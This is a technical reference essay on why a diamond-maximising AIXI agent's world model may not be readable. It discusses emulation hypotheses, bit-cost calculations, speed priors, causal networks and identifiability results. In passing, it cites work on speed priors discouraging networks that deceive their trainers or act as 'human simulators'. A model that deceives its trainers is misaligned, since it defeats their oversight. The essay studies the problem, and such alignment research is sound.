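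The second condition preserves AIXI's generality. Yudkowsky argues that a class of hypotheses can meet it "without every possible computer program constituting an explanation". For instance, a language for describing physical objects might explain any series of camera images by some arrangement of objects. But some arrangements of objects are computers, so such a language may still admit unreadable hypotheses.

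### AIXI-atomic

Yudkowsky tries out the idea by imagining designers who know the physics of about 1900, which had atoms but no nuclei. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, with the same limits on length and running time as AIXI-tl. Every hypothesis stores an atom as a number for its element, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. W counts each carbon atom whose list contains exactly four other carbon atoms, so the designers don't have to guess which part of a hypothesis represents diamond.

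The designers have to fill two gaps before the agent can run. First, classical physics conflicts with some everyday observations. It implies, for example, that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths (the ultraviolet catastrophe). Yudkowsky lets the designers patch the rules until they reproduce everything observed so far. Second, a universe of atoms doesn't specify where the agent is or what its camera shows. AIXI-atomic therefore assumes that each universe contains one impenetrable computer, its own, and that a fixed rule turns the simulated light hitting its webcam into image data. A bridging law is a rule of this kind, which turns a state of the modelled world into the agent's predicted observations.

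AIXI-atomic might well maximise diamonds in a universe made of classical atoms. Our universe has nuclei and quantum fields, so no hypothesis in the class represents it directly. As AIXI-atomic observes the results of quantum experiments, it has to abandon the hypotheses that describe ordinary atomic worlds. Yudkowsky expects the simplest remaining hypothesis to be a universe containing an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what reaches the webcam.

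W can read this hypothesis, including every atom of the giant computer. But the diamonds in our world are now only data in the computer's memory, and W counts only the carbon in the machine and its surroundings. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious how the agent would behave. Suppose the memory happened to store a 1 as a carbon atom with four carbon neighbours and a 0 as a carbon atom with three. The agent would then prefer actions that fill our world with things the machine encodes mostly in 1s, and it might value a bag of sand more than a diamond. Or it might look for a way to make the machine malfunction and turn into diamond.

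### Why ruling out a universe amounts to not caring about it

AIXI-atomic gives zero probability to universes made of quarks. Yudkowsky points out that the designers would get the same behaviour if they allowed those universes and gave them all the same utility. Like the programs that W always scores 0, universes with a constant utility can't affect the choice between plans. AIXI-atomic therefore makes the same choices as an agent that is 99.9999 per cent sure the world is made of quarks but only values diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

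By choosing the hypotheses, the designers also choose part of the goal, so they can't repair the agent just by adding new hypotheses. If they learned about quarks and added quark universes to the class, the agent's choices would stay the same until they also extended W to identify diamonds in those universes. Starting from quantum mechanics instead of atoms may not avoid the problem. Yudkowsky notes that physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may lie underneath them.

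### A computer inside a chemistry simulation

Better physics doesn't remove the problem. The 2025 forum post *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* considers designers who start with quantum chemistry simulation software, which can represent diamond accurately. They keep the software fixed and search for a starting state and a bridging law that together predict the agent's observations. The bridging law must stay the same at every step. Nobody feeds in observations while the software runs, so the starting state must contain all the information needed to predict them. Because the designers wrote the software, they should be able to inspect any later state and find the diamonds in it.

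But a computer can be built within quantum chemistry. According to the post, the search would likely find a starting state that contains one, along with a bridging law that reads predictions from its memory. The chemistry software leaves out gravity and simulates every particle in the same detail, even those at the centre of the Earth. A program on the simulated computer could include gravity and simulate distant matter in less detail, so its predictions would take less computation and probably be more accurate.

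The intended model is the hypothesis that uses a restricted language as its designers meant. An emulation is a hypothesis that uses the language to build a computer that runs some other program. In the chemistry example, the search chooses the bridging law, so an emulation can read its answer straight from the computer's memory. In AIXI-atomic, the bridging law is fixed, so the computer also needs something like a projector to put the right light on the webcam. The extra hardware makes the emulation longer but doesn't exclude it.

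The designers could forbid starting states that contain computers. The post says this might block the specific failure, but predicts that they still wouldn't get the intended model, because far more combinations of state and bridging law misuse the software than use it properly. That argument is informal, and a simplicity prior depends on the length of the combinations as well as their number. A ban would also exclude true hypotheses, such as a correct model of an office with laptops in it. An emulation differs from such a model because its computer produces the percepts, but a rule against that would fail whenever the agent's real camera pointed at a real screen.

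### How many bits an emulation costs

Neither Arbital nor the post puts numbers on the contest between the two kinds of hypothesis. The following calculation is this reference's own, and its figures are invented, but it needs only the weights of the universal prior. Let the intended model take a bits in the restricted language. Let a rival program take b bits on an ordinary universal machine, and let an interpreter for that machine take c bits in the restricted language. The emulation consists of the interpreter followed by the rival program, so it takes b + c bits. Its prior odds against the intended model are

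$$\frac{2^{-(b+c)}}{2^{-a}}=2^{\,a-b-c}.$$

If a is 12,000, b is 9,000 and c is 2,000, the odds are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the emulation, or about 10³⁰¹ to 1. Emulating the rival in the designers' chosen language adds 2,000 bits, but the intended model was already 3,000 bits longer than the rival.

A more awkward language might make the interpreter 5,000 bits long. The intended model then leads by 2,000 bits. But suppose it also predicts slightly worse, losing an average of δ bits more per observation than the rival. After n observations, the emulation's lead in bits is

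$$a-b-c+\delta n,$$

and it overtakes the intended model when n reaches (b + c − a)/δ. With δ at 0.001, that takes 2 million observations. A camera that takes 30 images a second would supply them in under 19 hours.

How large c would be depends on the language. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen collect several estimates in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025). Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. John Tromp compressed a universal program for combinatory logic, a very small formal language, into 425 bits. He also wrote an interpreter for a version of the lambda calculus in that language itself, which takes only 232 bits according to the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. For everyday programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000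 bits, because an interpreter for a language like Pascal could once fit into several kilobytes.

The table keeps a at 12,000, b at 9,000 and δ at 0.001, and varies only the interpreter.

| Interpreter (bits) | Leader before any observations | Observations until the emulation leads | Time at 30 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425 | Emulation, by 2,575 bits | 0 | none |
| 2,000 | Emulation, by 1,000 bits | 0 | none |
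| 5,000 | Intended model, by 2,000 bits | 2 million | 19 hours |
| 10,000 | Intended model, by 7,000 bits | 7 million | 2.7 days |
| 100,000 | Intended model, by 97,000 bits | 97 million | 37 days |

An interpreter made of atoms might be longer than any of these, since it has to describe the parts of a machine. But a language that requires long descriptions of computers can require long descriptions of everything else too. Suppose it describes a starting state by listing the atoms one at a time. A 20-tonne computer made of carbon has about 10³⁰ atoms, while the Earth has about 10⁵⁰, so an intended model that includes the Earth would be vastly longer than the emulation. If a short program can generate the starting state instead, both become much shorter, and the computer's repetitive structure helps shorten its description.

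The head start b + c − a is a fixed number of bits, while the penalty for worse predictions grows with every observation. The designers can therefore delay an emulation by making c larger, but they can't prevent it if some ordinary program keeps predicting better than the intended model. The intended model is safe from this only if it is as accurate as any rival. If it gives exactly the true probabilities, the chance that a particular rival ever gains 20 bits on it by luck is at most one in a million. Which of them is favored then depends almost entirely on a, b and c. AIXI-atomic would meet this condition in a universe of classical atoms, but in ours gravity alone would make the chemistry software fail it.

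The calculation compares only two hypotheses, and there are others in between. A modeller who finds that an atomic world gets one kind of experiment wrong could keep the world and add a small device to the webcam to correct the image. If the device took 1,500 bits, this hypothesis would take 13,500 bits, compared with 14,000 for the emulation in the third row. Its diamonds would still be made of ordinary carbon atoms, which W could count. But each new discrepancy would make the device's description longer, and at some point a full emulation would be shorter.

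One advantage of emulations is that they keep the agent's predictions good. By the invariance theorem, a 5,000-bit interpreter raises the limit on the predictor's mistakes by at most 5,000. But this guarantee holds only if the restricted language can run every program, including the opaque hypotheses.

### Explaining every sequence without running every program

A language can cover every computable sequence without containing an interpreter. These are different kinds of universality, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes three kinds, each stricter than the one before:

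- A machine is surjective if, for every finite string, some input makes it print that string.
- It is optimal if, for every other machine V, the probability it gives to any string is at least some constant times the probability V gives.
- It is universal by adjunction if it can run any other machine's programs after a fixed prefix, which acts as the interpreter.

Young uses a machine that copies its input to its output to show that surjectivity is too weak. The machine can print anything, and its hypotheses are very easy to read, since each is a list of the observations. But when it runs on random bits, it predicts every bit as if it were a fair coin flip. After a million zeros, it still gives the next zero a probability of one half, while a machine that prints only zeros gives it a probability of 1. The copying machine gives n zeros a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so no constant factor bounds the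 gap between the two machines for all n.

An optimal machine learns, but it need not contain an interpreter in the strict sense. Bauwens and colleagues trace the difference to the 1960s, when Solomonoff required "translation instructions" that could go in front of any program for another machine, while Kolmogorov required only that descriptions be as short as possible up to a constant. They give a simple language that meets the second definition but not the first. It is built from any optimal language by putting 1 or 01 in front of each program, whichever makes the total length even, and rejecting all programs of odd length. No prefix can act as a general interpreter, because an interpreter must accept programs of any length after it, and half of those lengths would make the total odd.

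Optimality is enough for prediction. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that the priors with the corresponding property form a strictly larger class than Solomonoff's, and that the convergence proofs require only this property. But this gains little for W. In the even-length language, for example, every opaque program is still present and at most two bits longer than before.

Friedberg numberings are a more serious test because they remove all duplicates. A numbering is a list of functions with one algorithm that can run the function at any place on the list. An ordinary programming language lists every function infinitely often, since a programmer can always add instructions that do nothing. The mathematician Richard Friedberg found a numbering in which every computable function appears exactly once. Liu states this result in *An Enumeration of the Primitive Recursive Functions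 Without Repetition*.

A Friedberg numbering can't contain an interpreter for an ordinary language. If it did, two ordinary programs that compute the same function would give two entries for that function, each consisting of the interpreter followed by one of the programs, but the list has no repetitions. For the same reason, no algorithm can translate ordinary programs into places on the list. If one could, we could decide whether any two programs compute the same function by checking whether it gave them the same place, and no algorithm can decide that.

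The list still covers every computable sequence. We could give the entry at place i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. Even if the right entry were at place 10³⁰⁰, a predictor using these weights would make at most about 2,000 mistakes, by the halving argument for Solomonoff's predictor. So Yudkowsky is right that a class can contain an explanation for every computable sequence even if some programs aren't explanations.

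But a Friedberg numbering doesn't make those explanations readable. *Learning in Friedberg Numberings* (Jain and Stephan, 2007) uses a construction for lists of sets in which each place follows one program from an existing list until that program seems to duplicate an earlier one, then switches to a simple finite set from a reserved supply. Most of the interesting entries are therefore ordinary programs under a new number, with whatever work tapes they had before.

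Removing duplicates can even do harm when the goal is about diamonds. The four programs for the closed box print the same images and rewards whatever the agent does, so they are the same function from actions to percepts. A Friedberg numbering has only one entry for all four, so the bit program, in which the diamond survives under the lid, and the vanishing program, in which it doesn't, can't both be hypotheses. The list still includes every possible set of predictions, but it can't express the difference W depends on.

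Such a list can also be very hard to learn from. Jain and Stephan study a learner that sees the members of a set one at a time and has to settle on a correct entry in the list. Every collection of sets that can be learned this way can be learned using some Friedberg numbering, but no single numbering works for all of them. With some Friedberg numberings, every learnable collection contains only finitely many infinite sets. These results are about computable learners, so they don't limit AIXI, but they would matter to anyone trying to build an approximation of it.

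The designers also cannot avoid the choice by averaging over languages. Young considers a prior that gives some weight to every universal machine and shifts that weight as data arrive, and proves that the resulting predictors are exactly Solomonoff's predictors, each for some choice of machine. If the designers gave most of the weight to a readable language and a little to every universal machine, the mixture would again include every hypothesis, including the opaque ones.

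### Charging for running time

An emulation has to simulate a computer in order to run a program, which sounds slow. A speed prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones. The version that Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose divides the usual weight of a program p by t(p, x), the number of steps it takes to print x:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

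A program's penalty in bits is therefore its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Because of the logarithm, running a million times more slowly adds only about 20 bits. An emulation 1,000 bits shorter than the intended model would have to run 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times more slowly to lose that advantage.

The slowdown may grow with the number of observations. Filan and colleagues prove that if one program keeps up with the data, others whose running time grows faster eventually lose all their share of the weight, but this can take a long time. Suppose the intended model takes n steps to predict n observations and the emulation takes n². The emulation is n times slower and is penalized log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits after a million observations and 30 after a billion. If it also predicts each observation 0.001 bit better, it gains 1,000 bits after a million observations and a million bits after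 a billion. If it predicts no better but starts with a lead of 1,000 bits, the intended model needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ observations to catch up.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's older speed prior, proposed in 2002, counts a program's length twice, up to a constant factor, which favors the shorter hypothesis. With a 5,000-bit interpreter, this doubles the intended model's advantage to 4,000 bits, but with a 2,000-bit interpreter it doubles the emulation's advantage instead.

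The penalty may also be larger for the intended hypothesis. In the chemistry example, the intended model has to simulate every particle on Earth, while the emulation simulates only the particles in a computer. If the time for one step is proportional to the number of atoms, simulating a step of a computer with 10³⁰ atoms is 10²⁰ times faster than simulating a step of a planet with 10⁵⁰. Even if the computer needed a million times as many steps, the emulation would still be 10¹⁴ times faster, and the speed prior would favour it by an extra 46 bits. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that, without very careful adjustment, a speed prior could likewise favour the human simulator in the diamond vault.

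*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues, more optimistically, that a well-tuned speed prior can largely prevent a learning process from favouring a network that pursues a simple goal of its own and deceives its trainers. This may be right, since deception requires extra thinking, which takes time. But an honest emulation that only predicts wouldn't need that extra time, and W couldn't find the diamonds in it either.

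A speed prior also gives up some of AIXI's generality. Filan and colleagues prove their bounds for environments whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of observations. Within that class, the penalty for running time adds little to the bound on mistakes. If a program of 700 bits predicts everything correctly and takes n² steps for n observations, the predictor makes at most 700 + 2 log₂ n mistakes, or about 740 in the first million observations. Unlike AIXI's prior, the speed prior is computable, although the only algorithm they give takes doubly exponential time.

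### Languages that can't express the alternative

Penalties make the emulation less probable but leave it in the class. The designers could instead use a language that cannot express an emulation. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* gives convolutional neural networks as an example of a hard restriction that succeeds. These networks process images by applying the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position.

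Suppose one layer turns an image of 100 by 100 pixels into another of the same size. If every output has a separate weight for every input, the layer has 100 million weights, and it has to learn from training that a strawberry on the left looks like a strawberry on the right. A layer that applies a single 3 by 3 filter across the whole image has only 9 weights. If the strawberry moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response to it also moves ten pixels to the right. Apart from small effects at the edges of the image, no setting of the 9 weights can make the filter treat the left side differently from the right.

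Softer restrictions have a worse record. The 1997 paper that introduced long short-term memory, a type of network with cells for storing information over time, describes "abuse problems" in which, early in training, the network tended to use its memory cells to supply constant offsets or stored the same information in two of them. In 2014, a simpler design dropped about half the machinery and worked about as well, which suggests that the parts may not have been doing what their inventors thought. The post also describes how researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tried to get each neuron in a network to stand for a single concept by changing the function that determines a neuron's output. This failed, and they turned to training a separate network to pick the concepts out afterwards.

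The post argues that beyond some level of expressive power, training or search can misuse any structure, and that Turing-completeness is only the worst case. Convolution avoids this misuse for one property, the equal treatment of positions, which designers can state exactly as a rule about inputs and outputs and build in. They have no such rule for when part of a hypothesis represents a diamond. A convolutional network guarantees that its filters respond to a diamond in the same way anywhere in the image, but not that any one filter detects diamonds.

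A hard restriction also fails the second condition for a transparent prior. For example, a purely convolutional layer can't distinguish a clock in the top left corner of the image that shows the time from an identical clock elsewhere that is a decoration. Similarly, if designers made AIXI-atomic's universes too small to contain the giant computer, every remaining hypothesis would mispredict quantum experiments. Ruling out the true universe has the same effect as being indifferent to it, so the agent would choose its actions by what they achieve in the least inaccurate of its atomic worlds.

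An atomic model might still be acceptable for some purposes. It can correctly track which stones are in which drawer even if it is wrong about the colours of light that hot hydrogen gives off, and designers might gladly accept a loss of 0.001 bit per observation for a model in which they can count diamonds. But a diamond maximiser would search for the plans that produce the most diamond, and the best plans might use nuclear physics, for example to make carbon from lighter elements. A maximiser using an atomic model in which elements never change would miss those plans.

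The emulation calculation suggests that the designers could try to make a and δ smaller instead of making c larger. They would need a language in which the intended model is already short and can adopt new physics without emulating a computer to run it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky hopes for a rich causal language of objects and categories, in which the simplest accurate hypothesis would already contain a category for diamond, in a list the designers know how to search.

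## Do causal networks make the hidden world readable?

The simplest causal language that Arbital suggests is the dynamic Bayesian network, which Yudkowsky calls an "unrealistic example" of a restricted class of hypotheses. Hibbard's agent also used this language, but its designers already knew there was exactly one hidden variable. An agent in a richer world would have to choose its own variables, and its designers would have to work out what each one represents.

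### Variables, arrows and time steps

A Bayesian network consists of variables and arrows between them, which never form a loop. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, which is called its parent. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow also runs from a cause to its effect.

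Suppose a network has four variables:

- Diamond (D) records whether a diamond is on a pedestal, with a probability of 0.5.
- Light (L) records whether the lamp is on, with a probability of 0.9.
- Camera (C) is aimed at the pedestal with a probability of 0.95, and otherwise at a photograph of a diamond.
- Picture (P) has arrows from the other three. It shows a diamond if the lamp is on and the camera is aimed at either a real diamond or the photograph.

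The probability of any complete situation is the product of one entry from each table:

$$P(D,L,C,P)=P(D)\,P(L)\,P(C)\,P(P\mid D,L,C)$$

A real diamond, a lit lamp and a camera aimed at the pedestal therefore have a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.43. For 20 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, the tables need at most 160 numbers, while a full list of joint probabilities needs more than a million.

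A program can find the causes of the picture in this network by following the arrows back from Picture to Diamond, Light and Camera. To see which of them mattered on a particular occasion, it changes one, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the picture. Removing the diamond changes the picture if the camera is aimed at the pedestal, but not if it is aimed at the photograph. When the picture shows a diamond, the tables give a probability of about 90 per cent that it came from a real diamond and 10 per cent that it came from the photograph. The designers still have to specify which of the three causes they want more of, as they do whenever they define diamonds as the causes of pictures.

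A dynamic Bayesian network has one copy of the variables for each time step, and arrows can run from one step to the next. Diamond at step 5, for example, has arrows from Diamond at step 4 and from the agent's action. The same tables apply at every step. If Z_t stands for all the variables at step t, and Z_t^i for the i-th of them, then

$$P(Z_t\mid Z_{t-1})=\prod_i P\big(Z_t^i\mid \text{parents of } Z_t^i\big).$$

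This format handles the diamond in the closed box well. We can add a variable for the lid, so that a closed lid makes the picture show the lid whether or not the diamond is there. Diamond still takes its value from the previous step and the agent's button press. W can read that value at every step, even when the lid is closed and the value doesn't affect the picture. W can also read a rival network in which closing the lid makes the diamond vanish.

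This works because we named the variables ourselves. In a network that an agent learned, the diamond might be represented by variable 17, with a table and some arrows but no label identifying it as the diamond.

### Memory cells as variables

Yudkowsky says that dynamic Bayesian networks can represent any Turing machine with bounded memory. He knew of no citation for this but would have been very surprised to be wrong. He is right, as a short construction shows.

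Each memory cell has its own variable, which records the symbol in the cell, whether the machine's reading head is over it and, if so, the machine's internal state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so a cell's next value depends only on the present values of that cell and its two neighbours. Every probability in the variable's probability table is 0 or 1. For a machine with 2 symbols and 10 internal states, each variable has 22 possible values and its table has 22³ = 10,648 rows. All the cells can share this table. A few cells receive the agent's actions and a few others hold the next picture.

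A network with about t cells can represent any program that runs for at most t steps, so these networks can match the simpler version of AIXI-tl. However, a network of fixed size can't match every program AIXI considers. For example, a deterministic network of 300 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so without new input it must eventually start repeating itself. It therefore can't keep producing the digits of π, which never settle into a repeating pattern. For any finite lifetime, though, a large enough network would produce the right digits.

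Brulé (2016), in *The Computational Power of Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, shows how to remove the memory limit without adding variables. If a variable can hold any real number, one number can store an entire stack of bits b₁b₂b₃…, with b₁ on top:

$$q=\sum_i\frac{2b_i+1}{4^i}$$

The stack 1, 0 is encoded as q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The top bit is 1 when q is at least 3/4, and 0 when q is between 1/4 and 1/2. To remove the top 1, the network calculates 4q − 3, which gives 0.25, the code for a stack containing only 0. Two such stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the head, so a fixed network with a handful of variables can run any program.

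These constructions preserve generality but lose the readability that made the language attractive. Brulé notes that each variable corresponds exactly to a component of the simulated machine, so a reader can tell which variable is a stack and which is the machine's internal state. But if the machine simulates a world with diamonds, the diamonds are encoded somewhere in the digits of q. In the version with one variable per cell, the arrows join neighbouring cells whatever program the machine runs. If the machine is universal, the program is part of the cells' starting contents, so even the tables are the same for every program. The question "What caused the picture?" still has an answer, but the answer might be a particular cell and its neighbours.

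A complete wiring diagram can reveal little about a system, even a microprocessor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in the Atari game console, which has 3,510 transistors. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors only perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need, but the results alone might suggest that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

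Engineers understand this chip because they know about registers and adders and can recognise them in the wiring. An unreadable network can therefore become readable to someone with the right concepts. But a designer of W would need a program that supplies those concepts for whatever network the agent learns.

Yudkowsky warns that the approach might fail if the only natural way for a network to represent the environment is an emulation.

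### Whether the data determine the network

Even if no hypothesis contains a computer, several networks can fit the same observations. Suppose someone records only whether a lamp is on and whether a light meter reads "bright". A network with an arrow from the lamp to the meter can reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly, and so can one with the arrow reversed. But only the reversed network predicts that tampering with the meter will affect the lamp.

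Networks that imply the same patterns of independence are Markov equivalent. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) gives the standard test, which is that two networks are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure occurs where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. In the four-variable network, the arrows from Diamond, Light and Camera all meet at Picture, and no arrows connect those three to each other. Someone who could observe all four variables could therefore determine the direction of every arrow, assuming that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow. Timing also helps, because causes come before their effects. Experiments, such as switching the lamp off, help too.

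The harder problem is that the agent can't observe Diamond directly, so it could describe the hidden part of the world with different variables. Suppose the camera is always aimed at the pedestal. We can keep Light and replace Diamond with a new variable E, which is true when either the diamond is there or the lamp is on, but not both. The picture then shows a diamond when the lamp is on and E is false. If we rewrite the other tables to match, the new network makes the same predictions for every sequence of actions, but no single variable stands for the diamond. An agent that maximised E would give an empty pedestal in the light the same score as a diamond in the dark.

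Even three yes-or-no variables have many such recodings, because their 8 joint states can be rearranged in 8! = 40,320 ways. Only 48 of these merely reorder the variables or swap "yes" and "no" within some of them. Unless we restrict which networks are allowed, all 40,320 fit the observations equally well, and Zhang and colleagues call the unrestricted model "trivially nonidentifiable".

They then prove that some restrictions leave only the 6 possible orders of the three variables. Each hidden variable must affect at least three observed ones. No hidden variable may affect every observed variable that another hidden variable affects. An observed variable must respond more strongly when all its hidden causes are present than when any is missing. Under these and some technical conditions, the data determine the hidden variables up to their order, except for a negligible set of parameter values.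 The data also determine the arrows between the hidden variables up to Markov equivalence, and the agent doesn't need to perform any experiments. A diamond that affected a camera, a scale and a heat probe could meet the first condition, but one under a permanently closed lid would fail it because it affects no instrument.

### Recovering hidden variables by acting

An agent can also use its actions to separate the hidden variables. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove a version of this in *I Act Therefore I Am* for joint-embedding predictive architectures. These neural networks turn each observation into a list of numbers and learn to predict the next list from the current one and the action.

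They assume that the hidden state consists of d real numbers. Each number s_i depends on some of the numbers at the previous step, the action and its own independent noise. A fixed function g turns the state into the observation:

$$s_{t,i}=f_i(\text{parents at } t-1,\;a_{t-1},\;\epsilon_{t,i}),\qquad x_t=g(s_t).$$

The theorem has two main conditions. The function g must be smooth and invertible, so that each observation determines the complete hidden state. There must also be at least 2d + 1 actions (7 for a state with 3 hidden variables) that affect the hidden variables in sufficiently different ways. For each hidden variable, Liu and colleagues take the first and second derivatives of its log probability, which makes 2d numbers in all. Compared with a baseline action, the changes that the other 2d actions make to these numbers must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted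 sum of the others.

To meet this condition, the actions must change how unpredictable the variables are, as well as move them. If the noise follows a bell curve with mean f and variance σ², the second derivative is −1/σ², so actions that change only the mean don't affect it and the condition fails.

If both conditions hold and training finds the best possible solution, the learned numbers z satisfy

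$$z_t=\big(r_1(s_{t,\pi(1)}),\dots,r_d(s_{t,\pi(d)})\big),$$

where π puts the variables in some order and each r_i is an invertible function of a single variable. Each learned number then corresponds to exactly one hidden variable, and the theorem rules out mixtures like E.

The designers would still have to find out which number stands for the amount of diamond. They would also have to check its direction, because r_i might reverse it, and an agent maximising the reversed number would destroy diamonds. Two examples with different amounts of diamond would reveal the direction but not the scale, which matters when the agent compares a certain gain with a gamble. For example, if z is the cube of the amount, the agent would prefer an even chance of 20 diamonds or none to a certain 10, because half of 8,000 is more than 1,000.

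Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems with known hidden states. They matched each learned number with a hidden variable and measured how closely the two rankings agreed, with 1 as a perfect score. With 5 to 10 hidden variables, the average was about 0.90 to 0.96. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 50 raised the average from 0.857 to 0.959. Recovering the arrows was harder, with a score of about 0.70 out of 1 in the best range of settings.

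They also compared their method with existing ones on four visual control tasks. On one task, the numbers learned by an existing method contained nearly all the information about the true state, which a decoder could recover with a score of 0.989. But matching those numbers with hidden variables one at a time scored only 0.485, because the network stored the information in mixtures, as in the recoded lamp example.

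For a diamond maximiser, the main obstacle is the condition that g is invertible. A picture of the closed box's lid is compatible with either a diamond or ashes inside, so g is not invertible and the theorem doesn't apply. In the simulations, hiding more and more of the observation lowered the score from 0.958 to 0.531. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that, for linear models, a number of experimental settings proportional to the logarithm of d can be enough to identify d hidden variables and the arrows between them, even if nobody knows which variables each experiment changed. However, its model also assumes that the observations determine all the hidden variables.

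The designers might not need every variable separately. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the weaker goal of recovering blocks of variables without separating the variables inside each block. A block containing a stone's position, size and material could be enough to locate diamonds, if W could decode it.

The theorems also assume that the world belongs to the class of models they describe. Liu and colleagues consider only representations with d numbers, one for each hidden variable. An AIXI-like agent that considered networks of every size would also consider networks that contain computers, which Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't compare with the intended model.

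### Approximations of AIXI that learn features

Hutter proposed an agent that learns dynamic Bayesian networks, but for a different purpose. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Hutter treats each situation as a single state with no internal parts, which he says suits only very simple tasks. For more realistic tasks, *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Hutter, 2008) describes each situation by a list of yes-or-no features. Each feature is a function of the agent's history, and its value at each step depends on the action and a few features from the previous step. The agent looks for the features, and the arrows between them, that give the shortest combined code for the feature and reward sequences.

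Hutter illustrates this with a robot that cleans two rooms and can see only the one it is in. A room becomes dirty again three days after cleaning. The robot earns 1 point a day for each clean room and loses 1 for moving or cleaning. Hutter's model tracks where the robot is and how many days ago it cleaned each room, counting up to three. It doesn't use the feature that would seem natural, whether each room is clean, because the robot can't see the other room. The model has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 states and predicts the rewards perfectly.

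This model is easy to read, but its features describe what the robot has seen and done, so any goal about them is a utility function over histories. If someone else secretly cleaned the other room, the features would stay the same until the robot went back. The designers also couldn't assign a value to each feature in advance, because the agent learns these features, which Hutter calls "agent-internal", itself. The agent's objective is reward. Hutter leaves the search for good features as a major open challenge and reports no experiments.

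In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built and tested a related agent that doesn't use a dynamic Bayesian network. Its features are yes-or-no statements about the history, written in a formal logic, such as whether the observed infection rate falls in a certain range. The agent first discards statements that don't help predict rewards. It then averages over all the tree-shaped models of a certain kind that it can build from the remaining statements, giving simpler models more weight. Five statements allow about 4.3 billion models, but an efficient algorithm computes the average without calculating each model separately. The agent plans by simulating possible futures at random.

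The agent equalled or outperformed two earlier methods on four small tasks: a taxi problem, a biased game of rock paper scissors, a betting game and a game about stopping bank robberies. The main test was a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. The agent saw test results but not who was really infected, and chose among 11 actions: doing nothing, or vaccinating or quarantining one of five groups. It lost points for positive tests and for its actions, and received a bonus for ending the epidemic. When vaccines were weak and infections were heavily penalized, it quarantined people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. When vaccines were stronger, it mostly vaccinated, but it never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice was useless.

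The agent started with 1,489 statements, and its selection method kept between 23 and 34 of them. Twenty of the original statements used estimates of the true infection rate, calculated by simulating possible epidemics and comparing them with the test results. The agent kept none of these 20 in any experiment. Yang-Zhao and colleagues blame the estimates, which tend to be poor when a problem has so many variables, so the agent might have kept statements based on better estimates. But it judges every statement by how well it predicts reward, and would discard even a perfect description of the hidden infections if the test results predicted reward just as well.

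*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes a later version that lets a person add new models while the agent is running. Each new model gets the weight it would have if its past predictions had been exactly as good as the agent's own. Designers could use this to add a model that represents diamonds explicitly, but the model would gain or lose weight according to how well it predicted rewards. Hutter's feature networks and these agents both take the reward as given, and neither was an attempt to specify a goal about the world.

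## Can a preference for short descriptions split a model into readable parts?

Observations may not settle which separate variables a causal network should have, but a preference for short descriptions might. Once we know what oak trees are like in general, we only have to remember how a particular oak differs from the rest. An agent looking for the shortest description of the world might form the same categories for the same reason, and diamond might be one of them.

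Modular induction is an attempt to turn this idea into an algorithm. It was proposed in December 2025 by an alignment researcher who wanted a model whose parts correspond to human concepts, so that designers could write a function that returns the mass of diamond in any state of the world. The researcher doubts that AIXI's programs could ever be read this way. Turing machines may be even harder to interpret than the huge arrays of numbers in a neural network, because a program can build other programs inside itself. Searching over Python programs instead probably wouldn't help.

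The researcher starts with an easier task, in which the learner only has to sort concrete objects into categories. The world doesn't change, and the learner sees all of it down to the smallest pieces.

### Repeated patterns in the Game of Life

The first attempt uses only still lifes from Conway's Game of Life, which are patterns that stay the same from one step to the next. One example is the beehive, a ring of six live cells that fits in a 4-by-3 box. The learner stores a pattern once, as a prototype, and replaces each copy in the grid with a pointer to it.

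Suppose a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains 50 beehives, all facing the same way. Giving the position of one cell takes 14 bits, so listing the 300 live cells takes 4,200 bits. A beehive prototype takes 12 bits for its cells and perhaps 8 for its width and height. The 50 positions take another 700 bits, for a total of 720. If the beehives always come in pairs with the same spacing, a second prototype can point to the first one twice. The second prototype might take 30 bits, but only 25 positions are then needed, so the total falls to 400.

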